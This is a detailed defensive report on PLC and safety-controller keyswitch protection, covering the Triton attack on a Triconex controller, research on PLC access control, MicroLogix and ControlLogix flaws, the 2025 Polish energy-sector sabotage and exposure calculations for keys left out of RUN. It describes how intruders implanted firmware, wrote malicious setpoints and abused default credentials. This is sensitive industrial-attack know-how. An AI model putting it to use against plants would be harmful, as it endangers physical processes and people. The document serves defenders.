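In the second stage, the new program altered the firmware, which a control program should never be able to do. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018) describes two flaws that made this possible. One let a program copy data to anywhere in memory, and the other let it gain privileges reserved for the firmware. With those privileges, the program placed a hidden component, the implant, in the copy of the firmware that the controller keeps in working memory.

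The Tricon checks for this sort of tampering by comparing the firmware in memory with the stored original, but the malware disabled that check. The attackers' software then overwrote the program it had downloaded with one that did nothing, leaving the implant in place.

The implant responded to a specially made version of a routine network message, which any device on the safety network could send. According to CISA, it could then read or change the controller's memory or run new code "regardless of the key switch position", including RUN. The implant handled these messages before the firmware's normal code did, and it never checked the key position.

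The implant existed only in working memory, so a full reset removed it, which made it hard to investigate. If Schneider's account of what happened in June is correct, the evidence disappeared when somebody pulled the processors out of the rack.

The malware worked on one main processor module, the MP3008, with firmware versions 10.0 to 10.4. The plant had version 10.3. CISA found that the sample failed on earlier and later versions, but could not say whether a modified sample, or one that used a different flaw, would work on them. Newer Tricons have a different type of processor and would need a different version of the malware. CISA's testers fixed the known bugs in the implant and confirmed that it could run code of their choosing on the vulnerable model.

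### What RUN would have prevented

There is good evidence that RUN would have stopped this malware. ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), the first version of the government's analysis, confirms that RUN and REMOTE both block downloads, and the later advisory adds that the malware needs PROGRAM to deliver its payload. E&E News reports that the intruders at the plant could overwrite only the controllers whose keys were in PROGRAM. This is the closest thing to field evidence, but E&E News doesn't report how many other Tricons the plant had or whether the intruders tried to overwrite them.

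However, the key protects the controller only if it is in RUN when malware tries to install an implant. Suppose an engineer turns the key to PROGRAM at nine o'clock for an approved change and back to RUN at ten. Malware on the workstation needs only a few minutes of that hour to install the implant. After ten, any alarm on the key's position has cleared and the Tricon rejects the engineer's next download, but the intruder can still access the controller through the implant.

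To recover, someone has to turn the key to RUN and then fully reset the controller, so that it starts clean firmware with the key already in RUN. A reset alone isn't enough if the key stays in PROGRAM and the intruder still has the workstation, because the intruder can repeat the download. Something similar seems to have happened between June and August. By Schneider's account, the June removal had wiped the suspect processors, but nobody had evicted the intruders, and two months later they were in six controllers. A plant that suspects an attack also has to collect evidence before the reset.

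A reset might not be enough against an attack that, unlike Triton, altered the stored copy of the firmware, because the change would survive a loss of power. ICS-CERT's first report described the stored copy as unchangeable, but Midnight Blue points out that engineers can upgrade this model's firmware over an Ethernet cable.

### What tripped the plant

The keyswitch had no part in either shutdown. According to Midnight Blue and Idaho National Laboratory, a validation check between the redundant main processors failed in August. The affected controllers went to their safe state, which stopped the process.

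Engineers designed these comparisons to catch broken hardware, such as a failing memory chip in one module. The comparisons caught Triton because the malware had bugs, as the FBI's notice confirms. Triton would try up to three times to write its program, and in CISA's tests any attempt after the first caused at least one main processor to fault. This may be what happened at the plant, but no public account confirms it.

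Jeffries and colleagues write that the malware could not bypass the controller's "internal security mechanisms". This seems too generous, because the malware disabled the check on altered firmware and was caught by a check for faults. Malware without bugs would presumably have passed that check and left the plant running. The intruders probably did not want a shutdown, since each one risked exposing them.

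Schneider's claim that the controller behaved as designed is fair. A safety controller should stop the process when it detects a fault in itself, and this one did so twice. But the plant discovered the intruders because they had made programming mistakes.

### Why were the keys in PROGRAM?

Nobody has publicly explained why the controllers' keys were in the PROGRAM position while the plant was operating. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), Midnight Blue, E&E News and Control Engineering all report that they were, but none of them says who left them there or when.

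Idaho National Laboratory, citing a talk by Gutmanis, reports that alarms showed that controllers were in program mode. The operators dismissed them because the plant's procedures required them to acknowledge such alarms only once a day. That rule makes sense only for an alarm that stays on, which suggests that the keys had been in PROGRAM for some time. If the early version of the malware required a key in PROGRAM, as the later one did, at least one key was already in that position during the June incident, two months before the August shutdown.

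One sentence in the laboratory's study contradicts all this. Citing the indictment, it describes the intruders as "placing the physical key in 'program' mode" on August 4. Software cannot turn the key, so the intruders would have needed an accomplice at the cabinet. No other account mentions one, and E&E News reports that the insider theory looked less likely as the investigation went on. The sentence is most likely a careless paraphrase of the indictment.

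The podcast Darknet Diaries blames laziness. It says the walk from the control room to the controllers takes ten minutes, and that nobody had approved any changes for that Friday evening. This is a plausible guess, but a long engineering project, a forgotten maintenance job or a deliberate local practice would fit the public facts equally well.

### The dispute over blame

Schneider and its allies placed most of the responsibility on the customer. At a lunch for journalists and analysts, a Schneider director said that "multiple security lapses" had allowed the breach and that following the controller's documentation would have prevented it. Larry O'Brien of ARC Advisory Group, an industrial research firm, listed the key left in program mode and the unlocked controller cabinets among the human errors. His colleague Eric Cosman, who co-chairs the committee behind the main industrial security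 standard, called leaving a key in that position inexcusable. The documentation supports their criticism, because it includes instructions to lock the cabinets and never to leave a controller in PROGRAM.

Security researchers placed more of the blame on the product. Midnight Blue described safety controllers in general as "insecure by design", with protocols that trust any sender. Dragos reported that projects for the older controllers contained two built-in accounts that the customer could not control. CISA judged that the Tricon's onboard security features were not an effective defence. After the government published its fuller analysis in April 2018, *ICS-CERT Updates HatMan Attack Report* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2018) described the implant's ability to work regardless of the key's position as perhaps the critical part of the malware, because it bypassed one of the main protections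 built into such systems.

Midnight Blue also criticised owners for poor basic security, while Dragos argued that neither "victim blaming" nor "product shaming" was reasonable. Dragos wrote that Triton used no real vulnerability, and Midnight Blue at first said much the same. Schneider contradicted this in January 2018, when it told a conference that the attackers had used a previously unknown flaw in the firmware.

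A comparison with a Tricon that lacked the two flaws shows that the two sides are mostly talking about different stages of the attack.

| Position of the key | Tricon with the two flaws | Tricon without them |
|---|---|---|
| RUN throughout | Triton cannot install itself | Triton cannot install itself |
| PROGRAM during the attack | Intruders can change the safety program and implant the firmware | Intruders can still change the safety program |
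| Back to RUN afterwards | The implant keeps obeying the intruders | No further downloads, but earlier changes remain |

The middle row supports Schneider. The intruders could have rewritten the safety program even if the firmware had no flaws, because the key was in PROGRAM and they controlled a computer that could reach the controller. The bottom row supports the researchers, because the flaws still allowed changes after the key was turned back. An owner who had noticed the mistake and turned the key would reasonably have thought the controller was protected.

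The customer made the mistake that let Triton in, but Cosman's word, "inexcusable", also seems too strong. Owners have to lift the protection regularly, and the design leaves very little room for error when they do. ICS-CERT's first report notes that plants change, that safety systems need reprogramming with some frequency, and that it is "rarely possible to never move the key from 'RUN'". While the key is turned for reprogramming, the unauthenticated protocol leaves the controller open to every computer on the safety network.

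Gutmanis and Schneider also disagree about Schneider's response, though both accounts could be true. Gutmanis, who was about to join Dragos when he spoke publicly in 2019, complained that Schneider had repeatedly promised his team information and never sent it. He first heard Schneider's findings when the company presented them at a conference. Schneider answered that one of its engineers had reached the plant within four hours of the August request, and that the plant had then hired FireEye and told Schneider to communicate only with FireEye.

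### What Schneider changed

Schneider published a security notification in December 2017 and began offering a service that collects data from a customer's Tricons, looks for the malware and helps to remove it. Since February 2019, customers have needed a support contract to use the service.

According to the FBI's notice, Schneider fixed the firmware flaws in version 11.3, released in June 2018. Schneider then recommended upgrading to version 11.4 of the Tricon CX, a newer model that complies with IEC 62443, the security standard from Cosman's committee. Some later Triconex controllers also check a digital signature on programming, so other computers can no longer pose as the engineer's. CISA warns that this protection is incomplete because the signing certificates are stored on the programming workstation. Intruders who control that workstation, as they did in 2017, could sign their own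 changes.

In March 2022, almost four years after the repair, the FBI found that older, vulnerable Tricons were still in use. It advised owners of safety controllers of any make to set up formal procedures for changing key positions and to audit the physical keys regularly. Neither the FBI's notice nor ICS-CERT's advisory mentions any change to how a Tricon reads its key.

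## What can still be changed when the key is in RUN?

The Triton intruders got in because the keys were in PROGRAM. But even if a plant follows the manufacturer's advice and has kept the key in RUN since the last approved change, an intruder on the control network can still change a good deal. On the controllers that researchers have tested, RUN blocked logic downloads very well but often left variables writable. It also may not protect nearby equipment with its own firmware.

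### What 19 controllers accepted while running

The broadest test is a three-year study by Ma, Wei and colleagues (2022), *Towards Comprehensively Understanding the Run-time Security of Programmable Logic Controllers*, which examined 23 PLCs from 13 vendors. They assumed an attacker who could reach a controller's network port but had not taken over the engineering workstation. They looked for design weaknesses and excluded ordinary software bugs, which a vendor can patch.

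They tested access control on 19 of the PLCs. They put each one in the modes meant for normal running, then used their own "rogue workstation" to request four operations: reading out the program, reading or writing variables, a run, stop or reset command, and a logic download. Three of the other four were Schneider models with a different scheme based on user roles. The fourth, a SIFANG CSC850, was apparently unusable after a program containing an endless loop damaged it in an earlier test.

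| Operation | PLCs that needed no login | PLCs whose password the researchers bypassed | Total out of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read out the program | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Read or write variables | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Run, stop or reset | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Logic download | 3 | 7 | 10 |

Most of the bypassed passwords failed because the vendor's programming software checked them on the workstation, so a modified copy of the software could skip the check. This was true of seven PLCs from five vendors. A Mitsubishi controller checked the password itself, but it did not verify that later commands came from the person who had logged in.

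Ma and colleagues counted a PLC as open if any of its running modes let the request through, so the totals describe each PLC at its weakest running mode. For example, two newer Siemens models count as open to stop commands because their read-access level accepted them, although their stricter levels rejected them. The paper also contradicts itself about the GE RX3i. In the text, the researchers report stopping it at its highest protection level, but their results table shows that it rejected the command.

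Most of the 19 PLCs rely on passwords or settings. Ma and colleagues report that Rockwell, Triconex and Hollysys (a Chinese manufacturer) use a hardware key to set the mode. The researchers tested five of these vendors' controllers in RUN.

| Controller in RUN | Read out the program | Read or write variables | Run, stop or reset | Logic download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockwell ControlLogix | Yes | Yes, for "public" variables | Not available | No |
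| Hollysys LK207 and LK210 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rockwell MicroLogix 1100, with a password | After bypassing the password | After bypassing the password | After bypassing the password | No |
| Triconex MP3008, with a password | After bypassing the password | After bypassing the password | After bypassing the password | No |

All five blocked the logic download, but only four of the other 14 PLCs did. Those 14 included a third Hollysys model, the FM802, which the researchers tested in its default mode. It accepted all four operations without a password.

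Five controllers is a small sample, and other differences between the products could explain part of the gap. But the last two rows of the table allow a cleaner comparison, because the MicroLogix 1100 and the MP3008 each had both protections. The researchers got past the password on each controller and still could not download a program in RUN.

The results for variables are much worse. The ControlLogix and the two Hollysys controllers let anyone read and write variables in RUN without a password. Variable writes are not on Rockwell's list of what RUN prohibits, and this test suggests that RUN does not block them.

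The Triconex result is harder to interpret. The MP3008 is the processor module that Triton attacked. According to Invensys' documentation, a Tricon in RUN rejects variable writes unless the control program allows them. The study reports reading and writing in a single column, so its mark for the MP3008 may mean only that reading worked. The shared column can't explain the study's result for the stop command, which the Invensys manual implies should not work in RUN. Ma and colleagues do not discuss the conflict. An owner who depends on either behaviour should test it on a spare controller with the same firmware.

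Blocking downloads also prevents some attacks that reach beyond the control program. Of the 23 PLCs, 14 crashed when the researchers loaded a program containing invalid machine instructions, and one Schneider model had to go back to the manufacturer for repair. They also wrote programs that broke out of the control program and ran code of their own on the controller. This worked on all three PLCs they tried, after they had studied each type for 36 to 50 hours. On one of them, the WAGO PFC200, they obtained full administrator rights. Another was the Hollysys LK210, where the RUN position would have blocked the download that the attack needs.

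WAGO and ABB confirmed the findings but replied that the behaviour was normal for CODESYS 2.3, the software they had built their controllers on, and that they could not change it.

### The MicroLogix 1400 flaws, position by position

Security advisories rarely state which switch position an attack needs. Cisco Talos' *Allen Bradley Micrologix 1400 Series B Unauthenticated Data/Program/Function File Improper Access Control* (2018) gives the required position for each of 12 flaws in a small Rockwell controller, all of which an attacker could use without logging in.

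Eight of the 12 worked only when the controller was in REMOTE or PROG. They would let an attacker overwrite the program, edit it online, force inputs and outputs on or off, or erase the master password. Keeping the controller in RUN protected its owner from all eight even before anyone had discovered them, which is the kind of protection that advocates of the keyswitch promise.

The other four worked in RUN, at least in part. Two of them only let an attacker read the program and the master password, which was possible in any key position. Another let the attacker change some network settings.

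The fourth was a variable write that could stop the controller. The attacker stored an invalid number in a variable, and the controller faulted when its program used that number. Rockwell's programming software doesn't let users enter such a value, but an attacker can build their own messages without that software. A plant that allows variable writes in RUN because it assumes they can only adjust the process could therefore have its controller stopped by one.

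According to Cisco Talos' list, two of the 12 flaws allowed changes with the key in RUN. Rockwell therefore overstates the protection in CISA's official advisory on these flaws, *Rockwell Automation MicroLogix*, when it recommends setting the keyswitch to "Hard Run" (RUN rather than Remote Run) "to block any unauthorized changes".

The MicroLogix 1400 has no key. Its mode switch is a screen on the controller's built-in display, according to Rockwell Automation's *Using the mode switch* (2014). Somebody has to stand at the controller to use it, which provides most of the benefit of a key. But nobody can remove the switch and take it away as they could a key, and firmware must both store the chosen position and enforce it.

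Cisco Talos also reported five problems outside that list. In one, a malformed network packet made the controller restart, enter a fault state and lose its program. The packet is not a programming command, so there is no obvious reason why the RUN position would block it.

Another weakness involved the plug-in memory module that holds a backup of the program. Without logging in, an attacker could make the controller copy its current program to the module. An owner can configure the controller to load that copy after an error or at every power-up. If an intruder alters the program while the controller is in REMOTE and saves the altered version to the module, a controller configured to load at power-up will restore that version the next time it powers on, even if staff have since repaired the running program and returned the controller to RUN.

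### A tank whose program nobody touched

In a hypothetical example, a controller fills a tank. Its program closes the inlet valve when the level goes above a high-level setpoint, which the operators have set to 80 percent. Some products foam more than others, so the operators adjust this setpoint from their screens, and the controller has to accept writes to it. The level rises by 1 percentage point a minute while the valve is open.

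With the key in RUN and the tank level at 70, an intruder on the control network changes the setpoint from 80 to 200. The sensor can't read above 100, so the program never closes the valve, and the tank overflows half an hour later.

The switch stopped the intruder from deleting the rule, reversing the command to the valve or adding instructions that would do damage on a chosen date, but the intruder didn't need to do any of these. An alarm on the key's position will not go off, because the key never moved.

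The operators might not see the new setpoint either. In another part of their study, Ma and colleagues intercepted traffic between 21 PLCs and their workstations. They could alter values in both directions without detection in 16 of the 18 protocols. An intruder who can do this could keep 80 on the operators' screen while the controller used 200. The intruder could also wait for an operator to enter 75 and change it to 200 on the way to the controller. A rule that accepts writes only from the operators' computer would not prevent that.

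Limits inside the program would help a great deal. The engineer can have the program check that the operators' value is between 60 and 85 before copying it to a second variable that controls the valve. If the value is outside that range, the program keeps the last valid value and raises an alarm.

| Value the intruder writes | Without limits | With limits of 60 and 85 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | The valve never closes and the tank overflows | The program keeps 80 |
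| 85 | The valve closes at 85 | The valve closes at 85, with 15 minutes to spare |
| 0 | The valve stays closed and the tank runs dry | The program keeps 80 |

The limits of 60 and 85 have to be constants in the program's instructions. If they were variables, the intruder could raise the upper limit and then the setpoint. Constants can change only through a logic download or an online edit. RUN blocks both, so the limits continue to protect the process from a bad setpoint.

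The form of the check also matters, because in standard computer arithmetic any comparison with an invalid number is false. A program that only checks whether the request is above 85 would therefore let an invalid number through, while one that requires the request to be between 60 and 85 would reject it. On an unpatched MicroLogix 1400, the comparison itself might cause the fault, so the owner would also need the firmware fix.

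The engineer also has to make the second variable read-only to outside computers. Logix controllers have a setting for this on each variable. On the older SLC controllers, the nearest equivalent is the "static protection" for data files that Rockwell Automation's *Client Software Authentication Security Vulnerability in PLC5® and SLC™ 5/0x Controllers* (2010) recommends.

The high-level setpoint is rarely the only variable that matters. If the program has a manual mode that lets operators hold the inlet valve open, the intruder can switch that on instead. The engineer therefore has to work out, for every variable that outside computers can write, what the worst permitted value would do.

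### Modules with firmware of their own

López-Morales and colleagues note that a PLC often contains several processors, each with separate firmware. On a ControlLogix, the keyswitch is on the controller module, but the Ethernet connection may be on a communication module in another slot of the same rack, so turning the key to RUN doesn't necessarily lock the communication module.

ICS-CERT's *Rockwell Automation MicroLogix 1400 Controllers and 1756 ControlLogix Communications Modules* (2018) describes a flaw that could let an attacker give a communication module a new network address without logging in, even with the controller in Hard RUN. The rest of the plant would keep sending messages to the old address and lose contact. The control program would be intact, but operators could no longer monitor or adjust it through that module.

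For the newest versions of the modules, Rockwell released a firmware update with a separate setting, Explicit Protected Mode, that the owner has to enable. For several older versions, it offered no direct fix and suggested measures such as firewalls.

The MicroLogix 1400 had the same flaw. Owners of the Series B and C models had to install firmware version 21.004 and then put the controller in RUN to block changes to its configuration. RUN did not block these changes before the update, so its protection depends on the firmware as well as the switch position.

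In July 2023, Rockwell disclosed a more serious flaw in the ControlLogix communication modules, CVE-2023-3595. It let an attacker run code on a module and alter the data passing through it. The attacker could change the tank's setpoint on its way from the operators' screen to the controller, which would accept the message as a normal setpoint change.

### Firmware replacement and signed updates

If a protection depends on the firmware reading a switch, anyone who can replace the controller's firmware can remove it. RUN prohibits firmware updates on Logix controllers, but much of the other equipment in a plant has no mode switch.

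Real attacks have often targeted that other equipment. MITRE's *Modify Firmware* (2026) lists four cases. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the Sandworm group overwrote the firmware of gateways that connected older serial equipment to the network. In the FrostyGoop malware attack, which cut off heating in Lviv, Ukraine, in January 2024, the intruders installed older firmware on the devices they reached. The other two are Triton and the 2025 attack in Poland.

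The usual defence is a digital signature. The manufacturer uses a secret cryptographic key to compute a signature from the firmware file. The device holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. If even one byte of the file changes, the signature no longer matches and the device rejects the update. The check doesn't depend on who sends the file, so an attacker can't install altered firmware just by stealing an administrator password.

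A signature check limits whose firmware the device will run but, unlike the key, does not limit when a change can happen. It works only if someone has turned it on. Even then, a signature check on its own would let an intruder install a genuine old version with known flaws, unless the device also rejects older versions. A check at installation would not have caught the Triton implant either, because the malware changed the copy of the firmware in memory and left the stored version alone.

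### Which protections were off in Poland

On December 29, 2025, intruders sabotaged at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident response teams, describes what they did at the substations that connect the farms to the grid. Each substation had a remote terminal unit (RTU), a device much like a PLC that lets the grid operator monitor and control the site remotely. Most of the affected farms used Hitachi's RTU560.

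The intruders entered through the sites' firewalls, which also provided remote access. They logged in to the RTUs' web pages with an account named "Default" and uploaded firmware whose first instructions they had corrupted. Each RTU then failed during startup and restarted in an endless loop.

CERT Polska's findings make it possible to list the protections one by one.

| Protection | State at the affected farms |
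|---|---|
| A second login step for remote access | Missing at every site |
| Separate network segments | Often present, but the intruders had administrator rights on the firewall that separated them |
| Changed passwords on the RTUs | No, the default credentials still worked |
| Signature check on new firmware | Unavailable before version 13.2.1, and off on every RTU that had it |
| Fix for a known way around the signature check | Not installed: it came with version 13.7.7, and the newest version in use was 13.5.2.0 |

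The farms were running four firmware versions, and three of them were too old to have the signature check. The fourth had it, but the owner had to turn it on, and nobody had. Even if the check had been on, the intruders could have bypassed it through CVE-2024-2617, a flaw that Hitachi had since fixed. But they would have had to know about the flaw and exploit it correctly on every unit, which is considerably harder than logging in with a default password.

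The sites' other equipment was no better protected. The intruders used default credentials to delete system files from RTUs made by the Polish company Mikronika and from some Hitachi protection relays, which detect electrical faults. If the installers had followed Hitachi's recommendations, the default account on the relays would have been disabled automatically.

Hitachi Energy blamed "insufficient cyber-hygiene" around its devices, citing default credentials, disabled security features and outdated firmware, according to SecurityWeek. CERT Polska found the same problems, but Hitachi chose to ship the devices with the signature check turned off. Many owners will never change that setting, and some will not know it exists.

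CERT Polska's account of the RTUs does not mention a keyswitch or a write-protect jumper. Hardwired write protection on the firmware memory would have stopped the corrupted upload, whatever passwords the intruders had. It would also have required someone to visit each substation, normally unstaffed, for every legitimate update. For equipment like this, a signature check that is on by default is probably more realistic.

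The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid operators could no longer monitor or control them. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Poland blamed Berserk Bear, a group within Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security company ESET blamed Sandworm, which belongs to Russian military intelligence.

The same morning, intruders attacked a heat and power plant that serves about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* made this attack public only in August 2026. The intruders had moved from a wind farm's cellular router into a private mobile network run by the grid operator, and from there into the plant through a WAGO controller that still had its default password. From that controller, they reached three Siemens controllers: an S7-300, an S7-1200 and an S7-1500.

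According to the plant's staff, the intruders put the controllers in STOP and locked the owner out in software by setting a password that blocked changes to the controllers' mode and program. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. The operators had to reset the controllers to factory settings, which erased the logs, and reload the programs from backups. Customers did not lose heat or electricity.

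The follow-up does not give the positions of the controllers' mode switches. Setting them to RUN probably would not have helped, at least on the S7-1500, where RUN is not a protected mode. The intruders may not have needed a password to stop the controllers. Ma and colleagues had tested one model from each of these three Siemens families, and all three accepted a stop command without a login in at least one running mode.

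## Why are keys left in the wrong position, and how much protection is lost?

RUN protects a controller only while the key is in that position. Staff who leave the key in REMOTE or PROGRAM usually have a practical reason, sometimes a good one.

### What staff gain from leaving the key open

Engineers leave the key in the wrong position mainly so that they can change a process without stopping it. On a Logix controller, the key must be in REM for an engineer to correct a timer while the line keeps running, or to restart a stopped controller from the workstation.

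Rockwell Automation tells owners to use REM or PROG during commissioning and maintenance, and whenever someone needs to change the program, configuration or firmware. Engineers who are still tuning a plant could need one of those positions on most working days.

According to Mustard and Ayala, maintenance teams also leave the key open to avoid walking to the controller to turn it, returning to the workstation to make the change, and going back to restore the key. If the walk takes ten minutes each way, as Darknet Diaries reports for the plant that Triton hit, the two round trips take 40 minutes, even if the edit takes five.

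At an unstaffed pumping station, someone has to drive to the site to turn the key. Censys' *Iranian-Affiliated APT Targeting of Rockwell/Allen-Bradley PLCs* counted 5,219 Rockwell devices that anyone could reach from the internet in April 2026. About 62% were on the networks of two American mobile carriers, which suggests field sites with cellular modems. Forescout found 4,407 in August, and more than 70% of the American ones were on mobile networks. Some of these modems may carry only readings and setpoints, which a controller still exchanges with its key in RUN. But an owner who also wants to change the program through the modem has to leave the key in REMOTE.

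Remote support creates the same pressure. In the forum thread *How Do I Hold the Output States When Downloading to an RSLogix 5000 PLC?*, one engineer says their company changes programs on controllers in the field over a VPN, an encrypted connection across the internet. A contractor who has promised to fix faults within the hour can do that remotely only if the key is already in a position that allows changes or someone on site can turn it.

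Finally, people forget. On another forum, PLCtalk, the user cornbread describes a technician who changed the program on an Allen-Bradley SLC 500 and then turned the key back to remote instead of run. The user asks whether the controller could correct this itself or at least raise an alarm.

How easily people forget to turn the key back depends on the controller. A Logix controller left in PROG does not run its process, so somebody soon notices, but one left in REM works normally, as does a Tricon left in PROGRAM.

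Official advice doesn't always help. The *Operating Mode Restriction* entry in MITRE's catalogue of defences gives "run or remote" as examples of appropriate positions for normal operation. Remote is tolerable on a Tricon, where it blocks logic downloads, but on a Logix controller it leaves the program open to changes.

### Nobody has published a sound count

No reliable figure seems to exist for how often keys are in the wrong position. Dragos calls a key left in Remote "a common finding" for its professional services teams but gives no number. Goswami (2025) reports in *Recurring Security Configuration Gaps in OT Environments and How to Fix Them* that controllers were in Program or Remote in "several environments" monitored by the security company ProArch. Mustard and Ayala say this happens "routinely". Yehonatan Kfir, chief technology officer of the security company Radiflow, wrote after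 Triton that operators "often" leave the key in Program so that engineers can make changes remotely.

These people have seen many plants, and their agreement is some evidence. But several work for companies that sell assessments, monitoring or a competing protection, and the plants that hire such companies are not a random sample. "Often" could mean a tenth of controllers or more than half. The two internet scans don't narrow that range, because they counted controllers that outsiders can reach and did not report key positions.

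Dragos' monitoring product records the key state of the controllers it discovers, so the company could presumably publish the share with keys outside RUN, at least for Rockwell's controllers. That figure would cover only plants that pay for monitoring, which are probably more careful than most.

### An illustrative exposure calculation

Without survey data, the best available approach is to assume some numbers and see which ones matter. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from any plant.

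Suppose engineers change a controller's program N times a year and leave the key open for H hours each time. After a fraction P of the changes, they forget to turn the key back, and it stays open for another D hours. The key's expected time open is then N × H + N × P × D hours per year.

With six changes a year of four hours each, planned work takes 24 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 0.27%. If staff forget to turn the key back after 5% of changes and nobody notices for 90 days, that adds 6 × 0.05 × 90 = 27 days a year on average, or 7.4%. If an alarm gets the key turned back within a day, forgotten keys add at most 0.3 days, or 0.08%.

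| Practice | Expected days open per year | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Key always returned on time | 1 | 0.27% |
| Forgotten after 5% of changes, found after 90 days | 28 | 7.7% |
| Forgotten after 5% of changes, found within a day | 1.3 | 0.36% |
| Key left in REMOTE for convenience | 365 | 100% |

Forgetting accounts for 27 of the 28 days in the second row. If the engineers forgot half as often, the total would fall by almost two weeks a year, compared with half a day if they worked twice as fast.

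The risk is also uneven over time, which the average does not show. At this rate, staff forget the key about once every three years, and it then stays open for three months.

A key could stay in the wrong position for the full 90 days, even though six changes a year come about 61 days apart. An engineer who finds that the download works from the workstation has no need to visit the cabinet, and might not ask why it worked. If the next engineer always visited the cabinet and noticed the key, the addition would fall to about 18 days, or 5%.

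A plant usually has many controllers, and an intruder may need only one. If each of 20 controllers independently has a 7.7% chance of being open at a given moment, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − (1 − 0.077)^20, or about 80%. The alarm reduces this to about 7%.

### An intruder who waits

These percentages apply to an intruder who arrives at a random moment, tries once and leaves. A more patient intruder can stay in the network until an engineer turns the key for approved work.

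MITRE's *Detect Operating Mode* describes how intruders read a controller's mode to find out whether they can reprogram it. Someone who has taken over the engineering workstation could repeat that check until the controller enters a mode that allows reprogramming. How long the intruder keeps access then matters far more than the share of the year in which the key allows changes.

Suppose again that there are six four-hour changes a year, now at random times, and that nobody forgets to turn the key back. An intruder who stays for a time T finds the key open at least once with probability 1 − e^(−6(T + 4 hours)/1 year). The added four hours account for a change already under way when the intruder arrives.

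| Length of stay | Chance of meeting an open key |
|---|---|
| One moment | 0.27% |
| 1 day | 1.9% |
| 7 days | 11% |
| 30 days | 39% |
| 90 days | 77% |
| 1 year | 99.8% |

If the changes come at regular intervals, any stay longer than 61 days is certain to include one.

Intruders do stay that long. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the Triton intruders were in the company's network at least 90 days before the August shutdown. Sources told E&E News that the intruders had meant to keep their access to the controllers and wait for the right moment to strike. Intruders may also be becoming more patient. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*, summarising Dragos' 2026 report, describes several state-aligned groups that spent 2025 identifying engineering workstations and collecting configuration and alarm files. An intruder could do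 that work while waiting for someone to turn a key.

By contrast, SANS Institute's *2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey* (2025) found that organisations detected nearly half of their incidents within 24 hours. According to the table, an intruder has about a 2% chance if the plant removes them that quickly. But the survey includes only incidents that somebody noticed, and patient intruders are the most likely to go unnoticed.

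The two models also lead to different advice. Finishing each change in one hour instead of four barely helps against a patient intruder, whose chance of getting an opening within 90 days stays at 77%. Combining the six changes into two sessions a year cuts that chance to 39%. To protect against this kind of intruder, a plant should therefore unlock the controller less often and treat each unlocking as a time when an intruder may be ready to act.

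### Alarms on the key position

PLC Security's *Secure PLC Coding Practices* (2021), usually called the Top 20, recommends in its second practice that plants keep controllers in RUN and raise an alarm to the operators when a controller is in any other mode. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, an industry group, sponsored the document.

Instrumentation Tools' *Track PLC Operating Modes* allows operators to acknowledge the alarm and carry on if they know that someone is working on the controller, but it recommends a second alert towards the end of the shift. The second alert helps prevent the key from being forgotten, because it comes while the person who turned it is probably still on site. It also allows a plant in testing to switch the alarm off if the plant isolates itself from higher-level networks. Where a controller has no hardware switch, the practice relies on software restrictions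 such as passwords.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) had passed on similar instructions from Schneider in an alert dated December 21, 2017, a week after Triton became public. Schneider told owners never to leave a Triconex controller in PROGRAM, to keep it in a locked cabinet, to remove and secure the key, and to display an alarm whenever the switch was in PROGRAM.

That alarm is narrower than the one in the Top 20 because it does not cover REMOTE. If it were copied to a Logix controller, it would miss the position that Dragos calls the most vulnerable, in which someone can alter a running process without the operators being notified.

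An alarm shortens the exposure only if somebody then turns the key. The Saudi plant had alarms for program mode, and its operators acknowledged them once a day. In the calculation, a plant that does this still has 7.4% added to its exposure, because nobody has gone to the cabinet to turn the key. It would help if operators had to enter a name, a work order and an expected finish time to acknowledge the alarm, and if the alarm returned after that time.

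An alarm also can't do much about a plant that keeps its keys in REMOTE on purpose, because it would be on all the time and operators would learn to ignore it. Another PLCtalk user, Don, remarks in passing that "all our processors are set in remote mode". At a site like that, management has to change the practice before the alarm can be useful.

Dragos also distinguishes self-clearing alarms, which disappear when the key returns to RUN, from retentive alarms, which stay until someone resets them. If someone opened a cabinet for ten minutes at night, a retentive alarm would still be on the screen in the morning.

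### Removing and logging the key

Rockwell and MITRE both advise owners to remove the key when nobody is using it. A supervisor can keep the keys in a locked box and issue each one against a work order, recording who took it and when. If a key has not been returned by the end of the shift, a controller may still be open to changes. The supervisor also needs to log the switch position, because if a switch releases its key in more than one position, a technician could leave the controller in REMOTE and still return the key on time.

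Key custody mainly guards against casual use of the key and forgetting to turn it back. It gives no protection from an intruder who waits for an authorized engineer to sign out the key and use it.

A plant can control the key only if the controller has one. Half of the exposed controllers in Forescout's scan were MicroLogix 1400s, whose mode is set through a screen on the controller. For those and for controllers with a toggle switch, the plant has to control access to the cabinet instead.

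At a distant site, keeping the key in custody means a trip for every change. An engineer who makes the trip can do the work with a laptop and turn the key back before leaving, which at least removes one common cause of forgetting. Owners who won't accept the trip could consider a gateway like the one Kfir's company sells, which sits in front of the controller and blocks configuration commands until an operator approves a session and the engineer logs in. Kfir concedes that nobody can hack a physical key remotely, but argues that a key often left in PROGRAM provides only "an illusion of security". That is fair, but the gateway is itself software, and the operator can open it from the plant's control system, so an intruder who controls that system might be able to open it too.

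### Reading the position in the control program

On many controllers, the control program can supply the signal for a key-position alarm. On Rockwell's, the Get System Value instruction copies the controller's status, including the key position, into variables the program can use. A few lines of logic then turn the value into an alarm on the operators' screens. Dragos recommends putting these lines in a password-protected block in a separate security routine rather than using scripts on the operators' computers, which intruders can reach and alter more easily.

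The method costs almost nothing and needs no new equipment, but it has gaps. A Logix controller in a program mode doesn't execute its program, so the alarm logic doesn't run. In that case the operators' station has to read the mode from outside the controller, which Rockwell's communication software allows. Dragos adds that after a full download, its version of the logic detects nothing until someone moves the switch.

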